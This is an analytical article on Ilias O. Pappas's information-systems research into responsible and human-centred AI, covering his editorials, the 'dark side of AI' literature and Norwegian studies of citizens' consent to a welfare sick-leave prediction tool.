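# Ilias O. Pappas on human-centred and responsible AI in information systems research

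## Background: Pappas's route to responsible AI, up to 2021

Ilias O. Pappas is a professor of information systems in Norway who studies artificial intelligence (AI) in organisations and society. He argues, nearly always with co-authors, that AI should be human-centred, that people and organisations should be accountable for what it does, and that its effects on society and sustainability should count alongside its commercial value. He came to this position from research on online shopping and what companies gain from big data.

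Pappas's NTNU staff profile, *Ilias Pappas*, lists him as a full professor in the Department of Computer Science at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim and a full professor of information systems at the University of Agder in Kristiansand. At Agder he leads a research group on human-centred AI. His Inforte speaker biography, *Pappas, Ilias*, lists the European Commission, Norway's research council and its labour and welfare administration among the funders of his projects. The welfare administration's support may help explain why so many of the group's later studies deal with public services.

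Pappas co-edits the *Scandinavian Journal of Information Systems*, is an executive editor of *Information Systems Frontiers* and is an associate editor of five other journals. He is vice-president of the special interest group on AI within the Association for Information Systems, the field's international scholarly society. He also chairs Working Group 6.11 of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), whose members are computing societies. The group dates from 2000, according to IFIP's *WG 6.11*, and took up the technical, economic and social sides of online business. Since 2001 it has run a yearly conference, now known as I3E, on "e-Business, e-Services and e-Society".

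These posts make it harder to tell what Pappas himself thinks, because much of the early material is in conference prefaces and guest editorials, where several people introduce papers that others wrote. The signatories choose a theme, say why it deserves attention and summarise the papers they accepted, but they report no data of their own. The order of their names is at best a rough hint of who wrote what.

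### What information systems researchers study

Information systems (IS) research studies how organisations and people build and use digital technology, and how it changes them. IFIP 8.2, a sister working group, describes its subject as the development and use of information technology in organisational contexts, broadly understood. In *Socially responsible information systems development*, Dennehy, Pappas and colleagues (2021) say that work on building systems has historically made up almost half of all IS research. They call IS an applied discipline, in which research should be relevant to the people who build and run systems. They also say that too many development projects still fail, for reasons that include the methods, the organisation and the people involved.

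Machine-learning researchers usually work on the model itself, testing whether a new training method makes it more accurate or cheaper to run. IS researchers tend to treat the model as one component and study what happens once an office installs it. Suppose a welfare agency buys software that predicts how long a person will be on sick leave. A machine-learning researcher would ask about the error rate, and perhaps whether it differs between men and women. An IS researcher would ask whether caseworkers follow predictions they doubt, whether managers cut staff because of the software, and who answers to a claimant it misjudged. The two fields overlap, since people in both study fairness, but they use different evidence, with IS researchers relying heavily on surveys, interviews and case studies.

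This outlook, called *sociotechnical*, treats a technology and the people, rules and work around it as one system. Vassilakopoulou, Parmiggiani and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible AI*, describe IS as "inherently sociotechnical" and conclude that IS researchers are well placed to weigh instrumental outcomes, such as efficiency, together with humanistic ones, which rest on principles. They hope that the two will reinforce each other in a "virtuous circle". This may not happen in a given case, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the text that the many demands on AI developers can conflict.

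They also think that, before anyone produces technical solutions, researchers should find out how power shapes AI, who benefits from it and whom it may harm. Many engineers would instead build first and measure the effects later.

### Responsible AI and human-centred AI

The same 2022 text has the most useful definition of *responsible AI*. Its first author, Polyxeni Vassilakopoulou, works at the University of Agder and is one of Pappas's most frequent co-authors. Both are named on 16 of the 31 items in *Selected Publications*, the list of the university's human-centred AI group. Pappas did not write this text, so its wording is evidence of the views of people he works with more than of his own.

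In 2022, Vassilakopoulou and colleagues defined responsible AI as the practice of "developing, using and governing AI in a human ...", with the aim of making AI "worthy of being trusted" and having it adhere to "fundamental human values". They wrote this definition because they found the existing ones vague and somewhat circular. Authors would list principles such as fairness, privacy and explainability, then define responsible AI as whatever meets the list. Some readers even took the phrase to mean that a machine could carry responsibility. The 2022 definition rules this out because only people and organisations can engage in a practice.

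The practice consists of deciding which applications of AI are desirable, deciding which characteristics a system should have for a particular use and setting, and building responsibility into the work of everyone involved, from designers and managers to regulators. An organisation therefore cannot simply buy responsible AI. Even a well-documented, explainable model would fall short in an office where nobody has the authority to overrule it. The definition leaves much open, including which values count as fundamental and who decides that a system has earned trust.

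*Human-centred AI* is an approach that starts from the needs, abilities and control of the people who use AI or are affected by it. Vassilakopoulou and colleagues define it more narrowly, as AI that amplifies human abilities "while preserving human control", and trace this version to research on human-computer interaction. They compare it with two related traditions. Computer scientists tend to speak of trustworthy AI, meaning systems that demonstrably meet stated requirements such as robustness. Philosophers and ethicists speak of ethical AI and ask which uses are legitimate. The 2022 definition draws on all three traditions, which is why it includes the terms "human-centred", "trusted" and "values".

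### From business value to social value

Little in Pappas's earlier publications points towards his work on responsible AI. In 2016 and 2017 he wrote mainly about customers of personalised web shops, users of social media, and students who learn by video or drop out of computer science. His preferred method was fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis (fsQCA), which identifies the combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. He applied it to personalised shopping in a 2018 article, one of the few he wrote alone. He was also working on big data with Patrick Mikalef, a colleague at NTNU. Big data differ from other data in their volume, speed and variety, and companies analyse them in the hope of gaining an advantage.

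The social theme appeared in 2017, when Pappas, Letizia Jaccheri, Mikalef and Michail Giannakos published a research agenda for social innovation and social entrepreneurship through big data. In 2018, Pappas, Mikalef and three others published a theoretical article proposing a model of how "ecosystems" of big data and business analytics could lead to digital transformation (major change in an organisation or society through digital technology) and then to sustainable societies.

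In *The Role of Big Data in Addressing Societal Challenges*, Quayyum, Pappas and Jaccheri (2019) tried to find out how much research there was behind that idea. They used a systematic mapping study, which counts and sorts the publications on a subject without weighing their findings. They started from the premise that research on big data had concentrated on business value, and they looked for social innovation, which they defined as a new solution to a social problem that improves on existing solutions and mainly benefits society rather than private individuals.

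They searched seven databases in August 2018 for work published since 2008. The search returned 593 papers, and 156 remained after screening and a few additions by hand. The relevant papers began only in 2012 and grew more frequent each year; 59% reported empirical evidence. They also looked for obstacles to using big data on social problems, but only three of the 156 papers mentioned any explicitly in the title or abstract. These obstacles included privacy, the difficulty of obtaining data, and analysis tools built for marketing but repurposed by police forces.

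That result is hard to interpret, because the authors extracted their data from titles and abstracts alone. A paper could discuss privacy at length and still be counted as not discussing it. They acknowledge this and call for a fuller review. They also note that their keywords missed relevant work, such as a study that used mobile-phone records to forecast the spread of epidemics. Yet they conclude that the mapping "proves" the potential of big data for the good of society. A count of publications cannot prove this, though it does show that researchers had become interested.

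Pappas is the second author. Quayyum's (2019) NTNU thesis, *The Role of Big Data in Addressing Societal Challenges*, which Jaccheri and Pappas advised, covers the same subject, so Quayyum probably did most of the work.

### Three conference volumes and a guest editorial

The study appeared in the proceedings of the I3E conference, held in Trondheim in September 2019. Pappas was one of the five conference chairs and the first-named of the proceedings' six editors. In their preface to the volume, *Digital Transformation for a Sustainable Society in the 21st Century*, Pappas, Mikalef and colleagues (2019) called for digital business models that "go beyond economic value" and create "shared value", a benefit to society as a whole as well as to each participant. They wrote that this would require companies, public bodies, universities, civil society and individuals to cooperate over data.

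The editors are optimistic, writing of "tremendous opportunities" in the data that people generate. Although they want research on societal challenges, they do not present digital technology as a cause of them. AI is a minor topic in the book. Three of the 65 papers fall under AI and the Internet of Things, including one by Mikalef and two co-authors on AI in Norwegian municipalities. The book opens with eight papers on topics such as mobile payment and hotel reviews. The organisers had welcomed any paper on e-business, e-services or e-society, so the title reflects the editors' interests more than the contributors' findings.

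A year later, Hattingh, Matthee and colleagues (2020) turned to harm in their preface to the next proceedings, *Responsible Design, Implementation and Use of Information and Communication Technology*. They wrote that a connected world brings "unintended, unpredictable, and often adverse consequences" for individuals, organisations and societies, in both rich and poor countries. They named security, privacy, trustworthiness, exploitation and well-being as pressing concerns, and called for responsible design and use based on "critical awareness and ethical practices". IS researchers, they added, should also examine their own questions, methods and theories. Some of the 87 papers fit the theme closely, including work on online harassment of LGBTQIA+ youth and on the ethics of using publicly available data.

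There is little evidence that Pappas's turn to responsibility began with these volumes. He was the fourth of six editors. The first three were from the University of Pretoria, which was to host the conference in the Kruger National Park until the pandemic forced its cancellation. One of his papers in the proceedings used machine learning on eye-tracking data to predict how users would rate the look of a website.

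By 2021 the theme had explicitly become responsible AI. In IFIP's *Call For Papers* for that year's conference, the organisers at Galway in Ireland started from the claim that the opportunities and negative consequences of AI had not been "evenly distributed". They listed surveillance, invasion of privacy, unemployment and malicious use as ethical concerns. They gave equal space to exclusion, saying that low income, poor education, location, culture, lack of trust or disability can keep people out of a digitised society, and that AI may open "new domains of exclusion and privilege". The suggested topics included the "dark-side of AI and analytics", the IS label for research on the negative and unintended consequences of AI use.

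Pappas is the fifth of six editors of the resulting book, Dennehy, Griva and colleagues' *Responsible AI and Analytics for an Ethical and Inclusive Digitized Society* (2021). As in Trondheim, the contents range well beyond the title, to supply chains, blockchain and customer behaviour, but Pappas's own writing was closer to the subject this time. He and Vassilakopoulou wrote the opening chapter with two other researchers. It reviews the literature on what chatbots allow their users to do, and is an early piece of the work on people and AI systems that Pappas and Vassilakopoulou have continued since.

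The fullest statement Pappas co-authored in this period is a November 2021 guest editorial in *Information Technology & People*, on which he is the second of four authors. Dennehy, Pappas and colleagues start from the failure of development projects. They say that researchers and practitioners have drifted apart, with academics neglecting what practitioners need and practitioners turning to vendors and consultants before journals. They argue that closer cooperation would let both sides use AI and analytics to design socially responsible systems and create economic and social value, without giving up rigour or relevance. They want ethics built into the development method, so that project teams deal with it directly instead of leaving it to professional bodies.

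They criticise their fellow IS researchers for responding poorly to others' calls to work on the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 social, economic and environmental goals that the United Nations adopted in 2015. They call the response "dismal and at best marginal", a judgement they take from earlier critics. They end with a call to foster ethical and sustainable systems, distribute the benefits of technology equally, and contribute to both knowledge and practice. Equal distribution is a far stronger demand than the shared value of 2019, and they do not say how a development team could meet it or how anyone could tell a socially responsible system from an ordinary one.

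The six papers they introduce do not settle the matter. One surveys 153 people on whether members of software teams will keep using business analytics. Another analyses Twitter posts about unreleased Apple and Samsung devices to help project managers manage customers' expectations. A third draws on 32 interviews with data analysts and consultants about how they influence decision-makers. The closest to the editorial's theme is a hospital case study, which deals with responsible design but hardly with AI. It found that the information staff recorded about heart patients was too impersonal to support a successful discharge.

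Pappas also continued his work on the commercial side. In 2019, the year of the Trondheim volume, he and Mikalef published a research agenda for realising business value from big data and a study of analytics and competitive performance, both with John Krogstie and Paul Pavlou. In 2021 he, Mikalef and three others introduced a special section on AI and business value in the *International Journal of Information Management*. The social argument developed alongside the business one, often with the same co-authors, and up to 2021 it rested more on prefaces and editorials than on studies of AI in use. The fuller case appeared in editorials in 2022 and 2023, and most of the group's evidence from citizens, managers and developers came after that.

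## 2022 to 2023: the case for responsible AI, and research on its dark side

In 2022 and 2023 Pappas published two editorials that argue for responsible AI more fully than the conference prefaces had. In 2022 Mikalef and three other researchers published an editorial that starts from the damage AI does. Mikalef also co-wrote one of Pappas's editorials, and the two lines of work share many examples.

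### From benefits to harms to remedies

In December 2022 the journal *Information Systems Frontiers* published a guest editorial by Denis Dennehy, Anastasia Griva, Nancy Pouloudi, Yogesh Dwivedi, Matti Mäntymäki and Pappas. The six editors introduce nine articles on AI for an ethical and inclusive society. They begin by saying that AI can bring companies new business value, better customer service, more resilient supply chains and safer workplaces.

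The editors write that organisations are spending more on ethical AI but still have to turn principles into practices, for example in how they design and govern systems. They also cite reports of burnout in the teams doing this work. They conclude, rather loosely, that educators should think about how to teach responsible AI, since teaching affects how users see AI and how future employees will build it.

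Most of the harms the editors name come from the public sector, where officials increasingly rely on algorithms to make or support decisions, including in health care. They mention privacy violations by police forces that use facial recognition, bias in software used by courts, racial bias in clinical algorithms and ungoverned military uses. Many of these systems are opaque, so even technical experts struggle to judge whether to trust a decision. The editors also mention the misinformation and hate speech that algorithms spread on social media, and they see a high risk that these problems together will erode trust in the algorithms used in public services.

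This part of the argument does not distinguish between whether a system deserves trust and whether people trust it. The editors want to ensure that people can trust algorithmic processes, partly so that society can benefit from AI. But a claimant may trust a benefits system that is biased against her, and a public that distrusts such a system is right to do so. Vassilakopoulou and her co-authors avoided this problem in their definition of the same year, which requires AI to be worthy of trust.

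The editors also worry about inequality. They write that Amazon trained a recruiting tool on masculine language, and the tool became biased against women's CVs. They also write that Nikon left Asian people out when it trained a model to detect blinking in photographs. The editors call AI systems "human opinions embedded in algorithms" and want people to question the results.

The editors offer two main remedies. One is to design "human-AI hybrids", in which a system interacts with people and learns from them instead of working alone. The other is explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their outputs in a form people can follow. The editors expect this to make bias easier to reduce. They also ask designers to consider unintended consequences, because people often use technology in ways nobody planned.

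These remedies fit some of the harms better than others. An explanation of why Amazon's tool rejected one applicant might look reasonable. Somebody would have to compare many applicants to see the bias, and would need the authority to withdraw the tool to end it. Nikon needed different training data. The editors present no test of whether hybrids or explanations reduce discrimination.

Some of the nine articles come closer to such evidence. Harfouche and co-authors spent four years designing an AI system with staff at a scientific research centre, who added their own knowledge and intuition to it. The editors report that the system enriched the organisation's knowledge, which is a reason to build hybrids but little evidence about fairness. Dattathrani and De studied a technician who used AI to screen patients for early-stage breast cancer, and concluded that AI influences such work more than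 older technology does. If so, keeping a person in the process may not be enough to leave that person in control. Papagiannidis and co-authors compared how three energy companies govern their AI.

Koniakou's article is the hardest to reconcile with the editors' remedies. Koniakou argues that human rights are a stronger basis for governing AI than ethical principles, and that human rights obligations should bind private companies directly. A company cannot drop a binding duty when it becomes expensive, as it can a design choice. Other articles are further from the theme, such as one that pools 72 studies to find out what makes shoppers buy the products a recommender system suggests.

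The editorial ends with three calls for research. The editors want academic disciplines, policymakers, governments and wider society to find ways of using AI to achieve the SDGs. They want IS researchers to explore future scenarios, for example through immersive virtual experiences, to design more resilient systems. They also want studies of auditing AI systems as a way to foster transparency, accountability and trust. Auditing is the most practical of the three, but it requires a standard to check against and an auditor with access to the system, and the editors leave both to later work.

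Pappas is the last of the six authors, and nothing in the text indicates what he contributed. But the call concerning the SDGs repeats a theme from the 2021 editorial he and Dennehy wrote with two others.

### Corporate digital responsibility and Industry 5.0

The June 2023 editorial is better evidence of what Pappas himself thinks, because he is its first and corresponding author. His co-authors are, in order, Mikalef, Dwivedi, Jaccheri and John Krogstie. The editorial is nine pages long and has at least 110 citations in Scopus.

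In the abstract of *Responsible Digital Transformation for a Sustainable Society*, Pappas, Mikalef and colleagues (2023) widen the subject from AI to responsible digital transformation, meaning digital transformation that answers to society and the environment as well as to owners. They want universities, private and public organisations, civil society and individuals to jointly develop digital business models that generate shared value and address societal challenges. Pappas and Mikalef had called for much the same thing, from much the same partners, in the Trondheim preface of 2019. The 2023 paper adds ideas from outside IS about what companies owe to others and what industry is for.

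One of these is corporate digital responsibility, the duties a company has for the effects of its data and digital technology. It extends the older idea of corporate social responsibility. Herden, Alliu and colleagues (2021), in *Corporate Digital Responsibility*, describe the term as a recent one for the responsibilities that come with the impacts, risks and opportunities of digitalisation. They polled 509 people in the United States about the opportunities and threats they saw in digitalisation, and took the answers as a sign that companies need a strategy. A poll of public concern cannot show which duties a company has.

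Other IS researchers thought the duty should extend beyond companies. Trier, Kundisch and colleagues use the broader term *digital responsibility* for the efforts of individuals, corporations and public institutions to create a digital society that is sustainable, fair and more inclusive. They give the example of chatbots based on large language models, which companies offer without fully understanding how they may affect users' ability to process information. Pappas and his co-authors keep the corporate term but also spread the work across society. However, when universities, companies and citizens are all responsible for a result, someone who is harmed may find it hard to hold any one of them to account.

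The other borrowed idea is the move from Industry 4.0 to Industry 5.0. Industry 4.0 refers to factories with connected machines, sensors, cloud computing and AI, which managers adopt mainly for efficiency. Critics objected that its promoters paid too little attention to workers, the environment and the ability to withstand shocks. Industry 5.0 uses the same technology for different aims. According to *The Futures of Europe*, its core elements are human-centricity, sustainability and resilience, and an industry that wants to provide true prosperity must include social and environmental considerations in its purpose. The European Commission formalised the idea in a series of reports.

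Pappas and his co-authors are drawn to Industry 5.0 because it emphasises human-centric approaches and partnerships between people and AI, and they describe a "shift" towards it. *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0* reports an ongoing debate among researchers over whether Industry 5.0 is a new industrial revolution, an extension of the previous one or a mixture in which both continue. Since the machines are the same in either case, a manufacturer could adopt the new label without changing anything. Evidence of a shift would have to come from the work itself, for instance from whether a new system helped a technician diagnose faults or was a step towards replacing the technician.

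Pappas and his co-authors also recommend sustainable ICT, meaning information and communication technology run with its environmental and social harms in mind, and want organisations to build its principles into their digital projects. They call for interdisciplinary research that covers several dimensions of sustainability at once. The abstract does not rank these aims, although a project can easily serve one while undermining another. Critics soon asked whether pursuing more than profit is enough to make a transformation responsible.

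As in Trondheim, the editors went further than their contributors, whose articles give the editorial's argument only modest support. The same five people edited the special issue, *Digital Transformation for a Sustainable Society* (2023), which has the same title as the Trondheim volume except that it leaves out the century. Its 17 research articles had already appeared online between July 2020 and May 2022. Four mention AI in their titles or are evidently about it, including one on a system for predicting mental health disorders and Mohammad Merhi's assessment of the barriers to responsible AI. Merhi's is the only title with the word "responsible" in it. The only title with the word "sustainable" belongs to a study of Industry 4.0 among Italian manufacturers. The other articles range from cybersecurity and virtual-reality tourism to social media in business-to-business trade.

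### Talks on human-centred AI

Pappas also made the case in person in these years, each time with Vassilakopoulou. AI4Users, a research project of the University of Agder and NTNU on AI in public services, lists three of their talks from the spring of 2022. On 2 March they spoke at Swansea University in Wales on human-centred AI in public service provision. On 23 March they presented "Human Centred AI: Human-AI Partnerships for the Public Interest" at a colloquium on public interest technology at Arizona State University. On 29 April they led a breakfast meeting on responsible AI for the University of Agder's partner programme. HCAI's *September 2024* (2024), a news page of the university's human-centred AI group, also lists a talk on "Human AI Teaming" in Halden, Norway, on 1 September 2024.

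The record of these talks gives only their titles, dates, places and speakers. The phrase "human-AI partnerships" appears in both the title of the Arizona talk and the abstract of the 2023 editorial. Pappas is the only person credited on both, so the idea of AI as a partner to people is probably one he holds himself, not just one his co-authors hold.

AI4Users' fuller account of a January 2022 course at NTNU, in which its researchers took part, gives some idea of what human-centred AI meant in this setting. Teams of master's students from different disciplines had to design a way to present an AI model to the citizens it would affect. They could choose a model that suggests support for an unemployed person, one that picks out student-loan holders for fraud checks, or one that predicts how long a sick leave will last. All three uses had been discussed in Norway, but none had been launched.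 The organisers wanted citizens to understand what the AI does and which data it uses. The teams had to take the model as given, so a student who thought the state should not score borrowers for fraud at all would have had to go outside the assignment to say so.

### Starting from the harm

In *Thinking responsibly about responsible AI and 'the dark side' of AI*, Mikalef, Conboy, Lundström and Popovič (2022) argue that researchers in their own field, IS, have mostly studied how technology makes people and organisations faster and better, and have tended to set its failures aside as outliers. The paper introduces a special issue of the *European Journal of Information Systems* that they edited to help correct this.

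IS researchers had already used the term "dark side" for addiction, stress, privacy breaches and fake news. For AI, the editors list bias and inequality, a lack of transparency, and a loss of human agency and freedom. They note that in most of the prominent cases, nobody meant to cause serious harm to society. They give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within 24 hours, after users taught it racist and misogynist phrases.

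The dark-side editors define responsible AI as a set of principles that ensure ethical, transparent and accountable use of AI, in line with users' expectations, an organisation's values, and the laws and norms of society. Vassilakopoulou and her co-authors, in the same year, found this kind of definition circular. But the editors also use the principles to study harm. They take eight, based largely on guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission: fairness, transparency, accountability, robustness and safety, data governance, laws and regulations, human oversight, and societal well-being. For each, they ask what goes wrong when nobody attends to it. Researchers can then use past failures to improve the principles, and use the principles to imagine failures that have not happened yet.

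The articles in the special issue describe the failures. The best known is Robodebt, an Australian government programme that automatically calculated and collected supposed overpayments of welfare. Rinta-Kahila and co-authors trace how it severely distressed citizens and staff at the agency running it, and cost the agency money. Marjanovic and co-authors argue that this kind of injustice is systemic in automated welfare decisions and that lawmakers must take care not to write it into law.

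Aaen and co-authors followed a Danish health-data project from its beginnings to its collapse. Its managers had permission to collect data on four diseases. As more people found uses for the data, the project grew well beyond that, and the authorities eventually cancelled all of it, including the part that had been legal. A check of the original design would have found little wrong, which is a good reason to study such projects over several years.

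Other contributors looked at companies. Giermindl and co-authors reviewed the dangers of people analytics, the use of data and algorithms to manage staff, and found that it can make decisions more opaque and distance them from people who could answer for them. Cheng and co-authors found that ride-sharing customers who see risks in an AI application see fewer benefits in it, and that they worry less when a company sets up safeguards and tells customers about them. This finding concerns perceived risk, so a company might achieve the same effect with better publicity.

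The editors' own most interesting argument is about human oversight. Organisations usually let AI make routine decisions and ask people to check the unusual ones. This works if errors look unusual, but if every decision has the same flaw, none stands out and the reviewer approves them all. The editors add that an unusual decision may be a good one, so removing everything unusual can also do damage. A learning system may gradually narrow what an organisation regards as acceptable until new ideas are rejected.

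They make a similar point about time. Researchers tend to measure bias in a single decision, such as one round of recruitment. But over a 30-year career, someone might lose a bonus or a promotion because of a small bias in the last two years, while the same bias in the first two could make them lose the training that the rest of their career depends on. When a surgeon reviews an AI recommendation, it matters how many seconds the review lasts and whether the surgeon is at the start or the end of a 24-hour shift. An audit of the AI artifact, meaning the system apart from the organisation around it, would miss all of these effects.

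The four editors acknowledge that their framework's principles are abstract and give practitioners little guidance on deploying AI. They also warn that researchers see only the harms for which they already have labels. That warning is in some tension with the editorial's own research agenda, which they arrange under eight familiar labels.

### How far the two approaches differ

Pappas and his co-authors start with a benefit that technology might bring and treat harm as an obstacle to it, while Mikalef and his co-editors start with a failure and trace it back to what people neglected. This difference affects what each group would study. Studying shared value would mean looking at large units, such as an industry or a public-private partnership, where it is hard to tell what caused what. A failure usually belongs to one project, and a researcher who follows that project for long enough can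 often find out who decided what and when.

The two 2022 editorials describe largely the same harms. Both mention Amazon's recruiting tool, opacity, threats to privacy and damaging content on social media. Dennehy, Pappas and their co-editors pay more attention to the police, the courts and the armed forces. The dark-side editors say more about employees, and only they treat conformity as a harm.

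The remedies Pappas's editorials favour are cooperation, new business models, and explainable systems that work alongside people. The dark-side editors want managers of AI projects to document each stage, so that someone can trace an error to its source, and to decide who is accountable for it. Both groups ask for audits, and the dark-side proposals would give auditors more to inspect.

They would also judge success differently. Pappas and his co-authors consider AI successful when it contributes to shared value, sustainability or the SDGs, while the dark-side editors require that it do no avoidable harm. A system could meet one standard and fail the other. Software that cuts a city's energy use might still treat poorer tenants unfairly, and a harmless chatbot might be useless. Neither group says how much benefit or how little harm is enough. The dark-side editors come closest to a workable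 rule. They propose that anyone who presents a new application of AI should discuss its limitations in fairness and, ideally, test for them. A journal could adopt that rule immediately, but it is hard to see how a reviewer would check an article for shared value.

Work on responsible AI and work on its dark side share both people and concerns. Mikalef signed both the 2022 dark-side editorial and the 2023 editorial, and Pappas had helped to edit the proceedings of the 2021 Galway conference, whose organisers invited papers on the dark side of AI. The dark-side editors ask how AI could support a circular economy, in which firms reuse materials instead of discarding them, and want researchers to measure the energy and resources that AI consumes. These proposals are close to the 2023 editorial's idea of sustainable ICT, but more specific.

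## 2022 to 2026: what his group found among citizens, managers and developers

In studies published from 2022 onwards, Pappas and his co-authors asked citizens, public employees and people who work with AI for their views. Stefan Schmager of the University of Agder is first author of most of the work on citizens, and Pouria Akbarighatar of most of the work on organisations.

### What human-centred AI means

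Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou began by examining how researchers define "human-centered AI". For their conference paper *Defining Human-Centered AI* (2023), they searched Scopus, a large database of scientific literature, in July 2022 for work with the phrase in its title, abstract or keywords. The search had no date limit and returned 215 items. After reading the abstracts, they dropped 95 items that were purely technical, hardly dealt with AI or did not help explain the concept. They dropped 11 more after reading the full texts. They looked for a definition in each of the remaining 109 and noted whether it was borrowed from other work.

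About two thirds had no definition. The rest most often used one by Ben Shneiderman, a researcher in human-computer interaction, who wants AI to amplify human performance while remaining reliable, safe and trustworthy. Shneiderman argues that more automation doesn't have to mean less human control. For example, a camera can focus automatically and still let the photographer override it.

Other researchers define human-centred AI differently. Wei Xu wants AI that is ethically designed and easy to use, but also closer to the depth of human intelligence. Mark Riedl wants systems that understand people's cultural expectations and can explain themselves to non-experts. In practice, a welfare agency that followed Shneiderman would give its caseworkers better controls, while one that followed Riedl might need to give its system much more personal data about each claimant.

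Schmager and colleagues combined the definitions into one of their own. Under their definition, developers should start by using human-centred design methods to understand the people who will use a system or be affected by it. They should then meet those people's needs mainly through augmentation (enhancing human abilities instead of replacing people) and control over how the system operates. The search could find only work that uses the label "human-centred AI", so it would have missed studies of the same problem labelled "trustworthy AI".

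Two years later, Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou published a longer journal review, *Understanding Human-Centred AI* (2025). It divides the concept into purposes, values and properties. The purposes include augmentation, automation and AI autonomy. The values relate to ethics, safety and performance, and the properties are oversight, comprehension and integrity. The review also examines how well existing design methods suit AI, discusses criticisms of the concept and proposes a research agenda.

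The list of purposes is surprising because it includes automation and autonomy, whereas the 2023 definition centred on augmentation and control. A system that takes over a task completely could apparently still count as human-centred if it had the right values and properties. This makes the concept fit more of the AI that organisations buy, but it also makes it harder to say what human-centred AI excludes. A developer who has to give up some performance for better oversight would also need a ranking of priorities.

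### Asking citizens about sick leave

The group's most detailed evidence comes from a project with NAV, Norway's Labour and Welfare Administration. NAV had developed a model to predict how long a person's sick leave would last, which could help a caseworker decide whether the person needed a follow-up meeting. European data-protection law restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes, so an agency may have to ask people's permission before it applies AI to records it already holds.

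Schmager, Grøder and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring citizens’ stances on AI in public services*, used the idea of a social contract to study how people would respond. A social contract is a hypothetical agreement in which people accept the authority of the state in return for benefits that only a state can provide. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's version, a government is legitimate only because the people consent to it, and it must serve their common good. Philosophers use the idea to ask whether people who live under a rule have reason to accept it.

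The idea suits a welfare agency better than the company-customer relationship that most technology companies' AI guidelines assume does. A person on sick leave cannot switch to another welfare agency the way an unhappy customer can switch shops, and the agency cannot turn that person away.

Schmager and colleagues apply the idea at three levels. At the macro level, they look at power and whether citizens believe the government will use it in their interest. At the meso level, they look at how people weigh their own interests against everyone's. At the micro level, they look at how citizens and the agency reach an agreement, including what the agency explains and how a citizen can refuse or object.

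Schmager and Charlotte Husom Grøder collected the data in 2022. They recruited 20 people aged 18 to 65 to reflect the Norwegian population on sick leave, and took gender and education into account. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their knowledge of AI at 2.2 on average and their use of technology at 4.65.

After some questions about trust in government, each participant worked through a mock-up of a welfare portal while thinking aloud. The mock-up opened with a notification about an optional AI prediction. Participants could then look at a chart of the process with and without the tool, a table of the personal data involved, and a display of how different factors affected predictions for different age groups. Finally, they chose whether to consent. The design was meant to make clear that they could refuse without giving a reason or facing negative consequences.

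Nineteen of the 20 participants consented. Many explained that they trusted the state, and one said, "I don't have time to read all this, but I trust the government". Another trusted a telecoms company only somewhat, because such companies sell information to others. Several wondered aloud whether they were naive.

Participants also saw a benefit to society. One had been called to meetings about returning to work while the state was paying for their radiotherapy, and thought the tool might prevent such waste. But another accepted the tool only as long as it remained possible to ask for a meeting, and one worried that displaying age groups categorised people and would hide what was particular about a case.

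The most common condition was that a person should stay involved. Participants wanted a caseworker to make the decision and to be there if they needed to dispute it. One asked, "Where should I complain to?" Two participants disagreed and thought AI might be fairer, since pushy people may get more out of a caseworker than people who ask for little. Schmager and colleagues point out that both sides want equal treatment. The two sides differ over whether a caseworker's discretion protects or threatens it, and settling that would require comparing actual decisions, not just interviewing people.

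The explanations had mixed success. Some participants loved the process chart, but others could not understand it. One compared the text to a lawbook, and another would have closed the data table at once. Some were surprised at how much data the government held, and some feared that an employer might see it. So people were reassured that explanations existed, though they had not read or did not understand them.

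Schmager and colleagues ask whether trust of this kind is enough for fully informed agreement. They also cite research suggesting that people who know more about a subject may trust AI advice less. If that is true here, an agency that wants a high rate of consent has little incentive to help people understand what they are agreeing to.

Their evidence that transparency builds trust is weaker. Participants rated their comfort with AI before and after using the mock-up, and about 40% gave a higher rating the second time, while 20% gave a lower one. There was no comparison group, and the first question was about AI in public services generally, while the second was about "such a tool". Someone could easily be more comfortable with a modest tool for scheduling meetings than with AI throughout public services, regardless of the explanations. The numbers are also slightly inconsistent. Ten people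 were comfortable at the start according to the findings, but eight according to the discussion, and the reported changes add up to 40% only if eight is correct.

Twenty interviews can show what reasons people give, but not how common those reasons are in Norway. The participants also had nothing at stake, because the mock-up made no decision about their own sick leave. Trust in government is particularly high in Norway, and Schmager and colleagues call for studies in other countries. Pappas helped to conceive the study and edit the article but did not collect or analyse the data.

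Citizens set a similar condition in another Norwegian exercise. For *Citizen workshop artificial intelligence in public services*, Teknologirådet, the country's technology advisory board, asked them to discuss a digital companion for pregnant women, an AI psychologist and a system for predicting which young people need help. Their advice included strong privacy protection, and they thought AI could supplement human professionals but not always replace them.

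### From interviews to design principles

The five researchers had reported the first results at a 2023 conference, where they attributed the positive attitudes to trust in government, human involvement and transparency. The journal article treats human involvement and transparency as one factor and adds the balance between individual and collective benefit.

Schmager, Samrat Gupta, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou then used a similar mock-up with 28 people for a 2024 study of transparency. They focused on how to word information, how to present it graphically and how much detail to give. After participants used the mock-up, the share who were comfortable with AI rose from about 53% to 65%, and the share who were uneasy fell from 17% to 12%. The 12% figure cannot be a share of all 28, since three people would be 11% and four would be 14%.

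The group then turned these reactions into advice for designers. In *Citizens-Focused Design Principles for Human-Centered AI in Public Services*, Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2024) argue that public bodies need AI designs that put society's needs before commercial interests. The same researchers added the views of public employees in *Human-Centered AI Design Principles for the Public Service Domain* (2025). Both papers use action design research, in which researchers build something with an organisation, try it out and revise it over several rounds.

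Schmager's 2025 doctoral dissertation has twelve principles, six for citizens and six for employees. *Artificial intelligence should help people, not replace them*, a University of Agder article promoting the research, lists them all. Those for citizens include using only necessary data, giving a simple overview first with details for anyone who wants them, and asking for consent properly. Schmager also interviewed 19 NAV caseworkers, most of whom were positive about AI. They hoped it would take over routine administration and leave them more time for people with the greatest needs.

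In one of the principles for employees, Schmager argues that a public system should treat everyone consistently, whereas commercial software often learns its user's habits. If a caseworker often rejects applications from young men, the AI should not learn to do the same. This partly addresses the worry about unequal treatment, but a system trained on the past decisions of all caseworkers could still pick up a bias they share.

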